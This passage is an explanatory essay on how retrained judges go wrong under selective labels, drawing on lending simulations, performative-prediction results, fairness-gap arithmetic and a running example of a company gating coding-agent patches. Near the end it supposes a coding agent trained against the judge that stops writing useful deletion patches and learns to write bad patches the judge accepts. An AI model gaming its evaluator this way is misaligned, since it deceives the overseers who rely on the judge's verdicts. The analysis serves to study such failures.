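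Suppose a change is 2 points better than the current version, the noise is 4 points and the system reconsiders 10% of rejected changes. The system loses the change 28% of the time if the current version's score is accurate, and 45% of the time if that score is 2 points too high. The score is likely to be somewhat too high because the current version won earlier comparisons partly through luck. The estimate for a rejected change is too low on average and stays that way, whereas a change the system continues with gets new trials that can correct its estimate.

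### Recall that rises by itself

Measured performance can improve while the judge stays the same or gets worse. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank using repayment records from Taiwan, China and the United States. The bank trained its first model on a random sample of borrowers. In each later round, it accepted the new applicants its model predicted would repay, added them to its data and retrained the model. For comparison, the researchers trained an "oracle" model on the outcomes of all applicants.

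The oracle's results stayed roughly constant. The bank's model became less accurate in almost every setting, but its recall rose substantially and its precision held steady or rose slightly. According to Scarone and Baeza-Yates, recall rose because correctly accepted borrowers kept accumulating in the data, while false rejects entered only through the first random sample.

The patch company could produce the same illusion. Suppose it merged all of its first 1,000 patches to get training data. Of those, 700 worked, and the judge would have accepted 500 of the 700. The judge then takes over and performs exactly as well on every later batch:

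| Patches judged so far | Working patches accepted | Known false rejects | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 200 | 88% |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 94% |

True recall is 71% throughout. The company could avoid the error by measuring recall only on patches it merged regardless of the judge's verdict, although the first 1,000 patches will become less typical as its coding agent changes.

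### Reject inference inside the loop

Filling in the missing outcomes before each retraining can also make a judge look better than it is. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, summarises a follow-up study with Baeza-Yates that tested this over ten rounds of lending. The study compared seven strategies, using three lending datasets and two types of model. One strategy trained only on accepted applicants, one was the oracle, and the other five inferred outcomes for rejected applicants.

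In the Taiwanese data, 22.0% of all borrowers defaulted. After ten rounds, defaulters made up 17.1% of the training data for the strategy that used only accepted applicants, and 26.8% for simple extrapolation, which labels rejected applicants using the model's own predictions. Extrapolation overstated the default rate by about as much as using only accepted applicants understated it.

Yet extrapolation had the highest accuracy and recall of the seven strategies in all six combinations of data and model. The oracle, which trained on real outcomes for all applicants, was less accurate than the model trained only on accepted applicants. A lender that chose by accuracy would therefore have picked a model trained partly on invented labels over one trained on real outcomes. A likely reason is that a model can easily reproduce labels based on a similar model's predictions.

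According to the abstract of the full study, however, recall can collapse while accuracy rises. Recall may mean different things in the two accounts, such as the share of good borrowers accepted in one and the share of defaulters caught in the other. In both accounts, accuracy is a poor guide to which strategy works.

Two of the inference methods kept the share of defaulters close to 22%. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a method can get the overall share right while labelling the wrong people as defaulters. One of the two, fuzzy augmentation, uses the kind of fractional labels that Ehrhardt and colleagues proved add no information to a logistic regression. The patch company couldn't check the overall share from its log, because it doesn't know what share of all its patches would fail. Scarone found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how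 unrepresentative the training data had become.

### When the population responds to the judge

In these simulations, the applicants stay the same whatever the model does. But a coding agent may learn what the judge accepts and change how it writes patches. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, because deploying a model changes the population it has to predict.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues showed when repeated retraining settles down. It can reach a *stable* model, meaning one that is the best fit to the population it produces. Let ε limit how much the population changes when the model changes, let β limit how much the slope of the training loss changes when the data change, and let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges to a stable model if

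εβ/γ < 1.

Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least that factor. The proof assumes that the developer sees every outcome.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly retraining can go without that assumption. Every case in the example would succeed if accepted, and 10% are of type +1 while 90% are of type −1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to an upper limit. It scores each case by multiplying θ by the case's type, and accepts scores of 0 or more.

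Any θ above 0 makes the model accept only type +1, so its retraining data contains only successes. Retraining then raises θ to its limit, because a larger θ makes the model more confident about those successes. If outcomes were available for every case, retraining would set θ to 0, and the model would accept them all.

If the limit is 5, the final model gives the rejected type a 0.7% chance of success, although the true chance is 100%. Its average training loss (the binary cross-entropy) is below 0.01 on accepted cases but 4.5 on all cases, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0. The population doesn't respond to the model in this example, so selective labels alone cause the failure. But the model is unusually restricted, since it can't raise one type's score without lowering the other's, and a more flexible model might do better.

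### Training against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower and an upper limit on each rejected case's chance of success, then training the model against the value within those limits that gives the highest expected loss. Accepted cases keep their real outcomes. Because the expected loss is linear in the chance of success, the worst value for a rejected case is always at one of the two limits.

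The limits can start at 0% and 100%. The analyst narrows them by assuming a maximum rate at which the chance of success changes as cases become less alike. For example, patches scoring 70 work about 85% of the time. If the success rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score, patches scoring 60 work between 75% and 95% of the time, and patches scoring 45 work between 60% and 100% of the time.

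The method has a weaker guarantee than ordinary retraining with full outcomes. Let η stand for εβ/γ, and let κ be the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make to the model in one round. If η is below 1 and the limits are correct, the model eventually stays within about

κ/(1 − η)

of the stable model. It may keep moving within that distance, because Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that it converges. The bound on κ is smaller when the judge rejects fewer cases or the limits are narrower.

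They tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, where each decision also changed applicants' later scores. After 400 rounds, it performed about as well as a model retrained on every outcome. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds instead of just the last one made almost no difference. A doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants.

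The main test gave the method the correct limit on how fast repayment could change between similar applicants. When the researchers estimated that limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, the estimate was almost twice the true value, but the average loss rose by only 0.001. The patch company couldn't estimate the limit from merged patches alone. If its rejected patches average a score of 45, the one-point limit implies that at least 60% of them would work. The limit therefore rules out world A, where only a tenth would work, even though the log contains no evidence against it.

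### Distorted gaps between groups

A team may also retrain its judge to equalize recall across groups of users, so that good outputs have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they are for. But recall measured only on accepted outputs is always 100%, so the measured gap between groups is zero however unequal the judge is.

The same three researchers used a lending simulation to study the consequences in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026). Three algorithms designed to limit the recall gap using data from accepted applicants only ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 for an algorithm that did not account for fairness.

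Inferring outcomes for rejected cases makes the gap measurable but can distort it. Suppose the team compares the share of good cases in groups 1 and 0. Let r be the share of a group that the judge rejects, and let e be how far the inferred labels overstate the success rate among those rejected cases. Then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀).

Equal errors in the inferred labels don't cancel when comparing two groups unless the judge also rejects both groups equally often. Suppose a harm filter blocks 10% of English replies and 40% of Swahili replies, and replies in both languages are equally likely to be harmless. If the inferred labels understate the harmless share of blocked replies by 30 points in both languages, the estimated harmless share of all replies will be 3 points too low for English and 12 points too low for Swahili. This creates a false 9-point gap. If the labels overstated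 the share by 30 points instead, they could hide a real 9-point gap.

The researchers' own method discourages decisions that make accepted and rejected cases too different, so that predictions learned from one group are more reliable for the other. It reduced the true recall gap in the lending simulation to 3 points, but the lender's gain fell from about 627 units to 246. In a school-admissions simulation that measured a different gap, the method's gap was 12 points, compared with 14 to 18 for methods without access to the missing outcomes. The method needs accepted and rejected cases to overlap, so it doesn't suit a gate with a fixed threshold.

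### Reward models and the generators they train

The evidence on retraining so far comes from proofs and simulations, mostly of lending, and none of it involves language-model judges. The mechanism should also apply to reward models, but the size of its effect there is unknown.

Suppose a reward model picks the best of several answers and its developer regularly retrains it on user feedback. If the model overrates long answers, users see many of them and their complaints can correct the error. Users see few short answers if the model underrates them, but a short answer still wins whenever its rivals score even lower, so permanent censoring is less likely than with a gate. However, most of the short answers that win may be replies to simple questions, where every candidate is short. The retrained model could learn that short answers suit simple questions and still underrate them for harder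 ones.

Developers also use reward models to train the system that writes the outputs, which changes what there is to judge. If the patch company trains its coding agent to satisfy the judge, the agent may stop writing deletion patches. Suppose it now writes 20 a month instead of 1,000:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion patches written | 1,000 | 20 |
| Of those, would work but rejected | 800 | 16 |
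| Expected number in a 5% random release | 50 | 1 |

Even if the judge hasn't changed, its recall rises because there are fewer good patches for it to reject. The company has lost a useful way of fixing bugs, and random release now provides little evidence of the mistake.

The agent may also learn to write bad patches that the judge accepts. Those patches eventually fail, so retraining can correct the judge, but the agent may then find new weaknesses. The result from Perdomo and colleagues offers little assurance that this cycle will stabilize. It requires the agent to respond only mildly to changes in the judge, and the loss function to have a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have.

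The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues provides some evidence that training a language model against a rating can make the rating less useful. It didn't involve selective labels or a retrained judge, so it supports only part of the argument.

The company can keep a varied set of patches from before it trained the agent, including randomly released ones with known outcomes. It can run each new version of the judge on this set without merging anything. If the judge still rejects deletion patches that worked, the company will find out even after its agent has stopped writing them.
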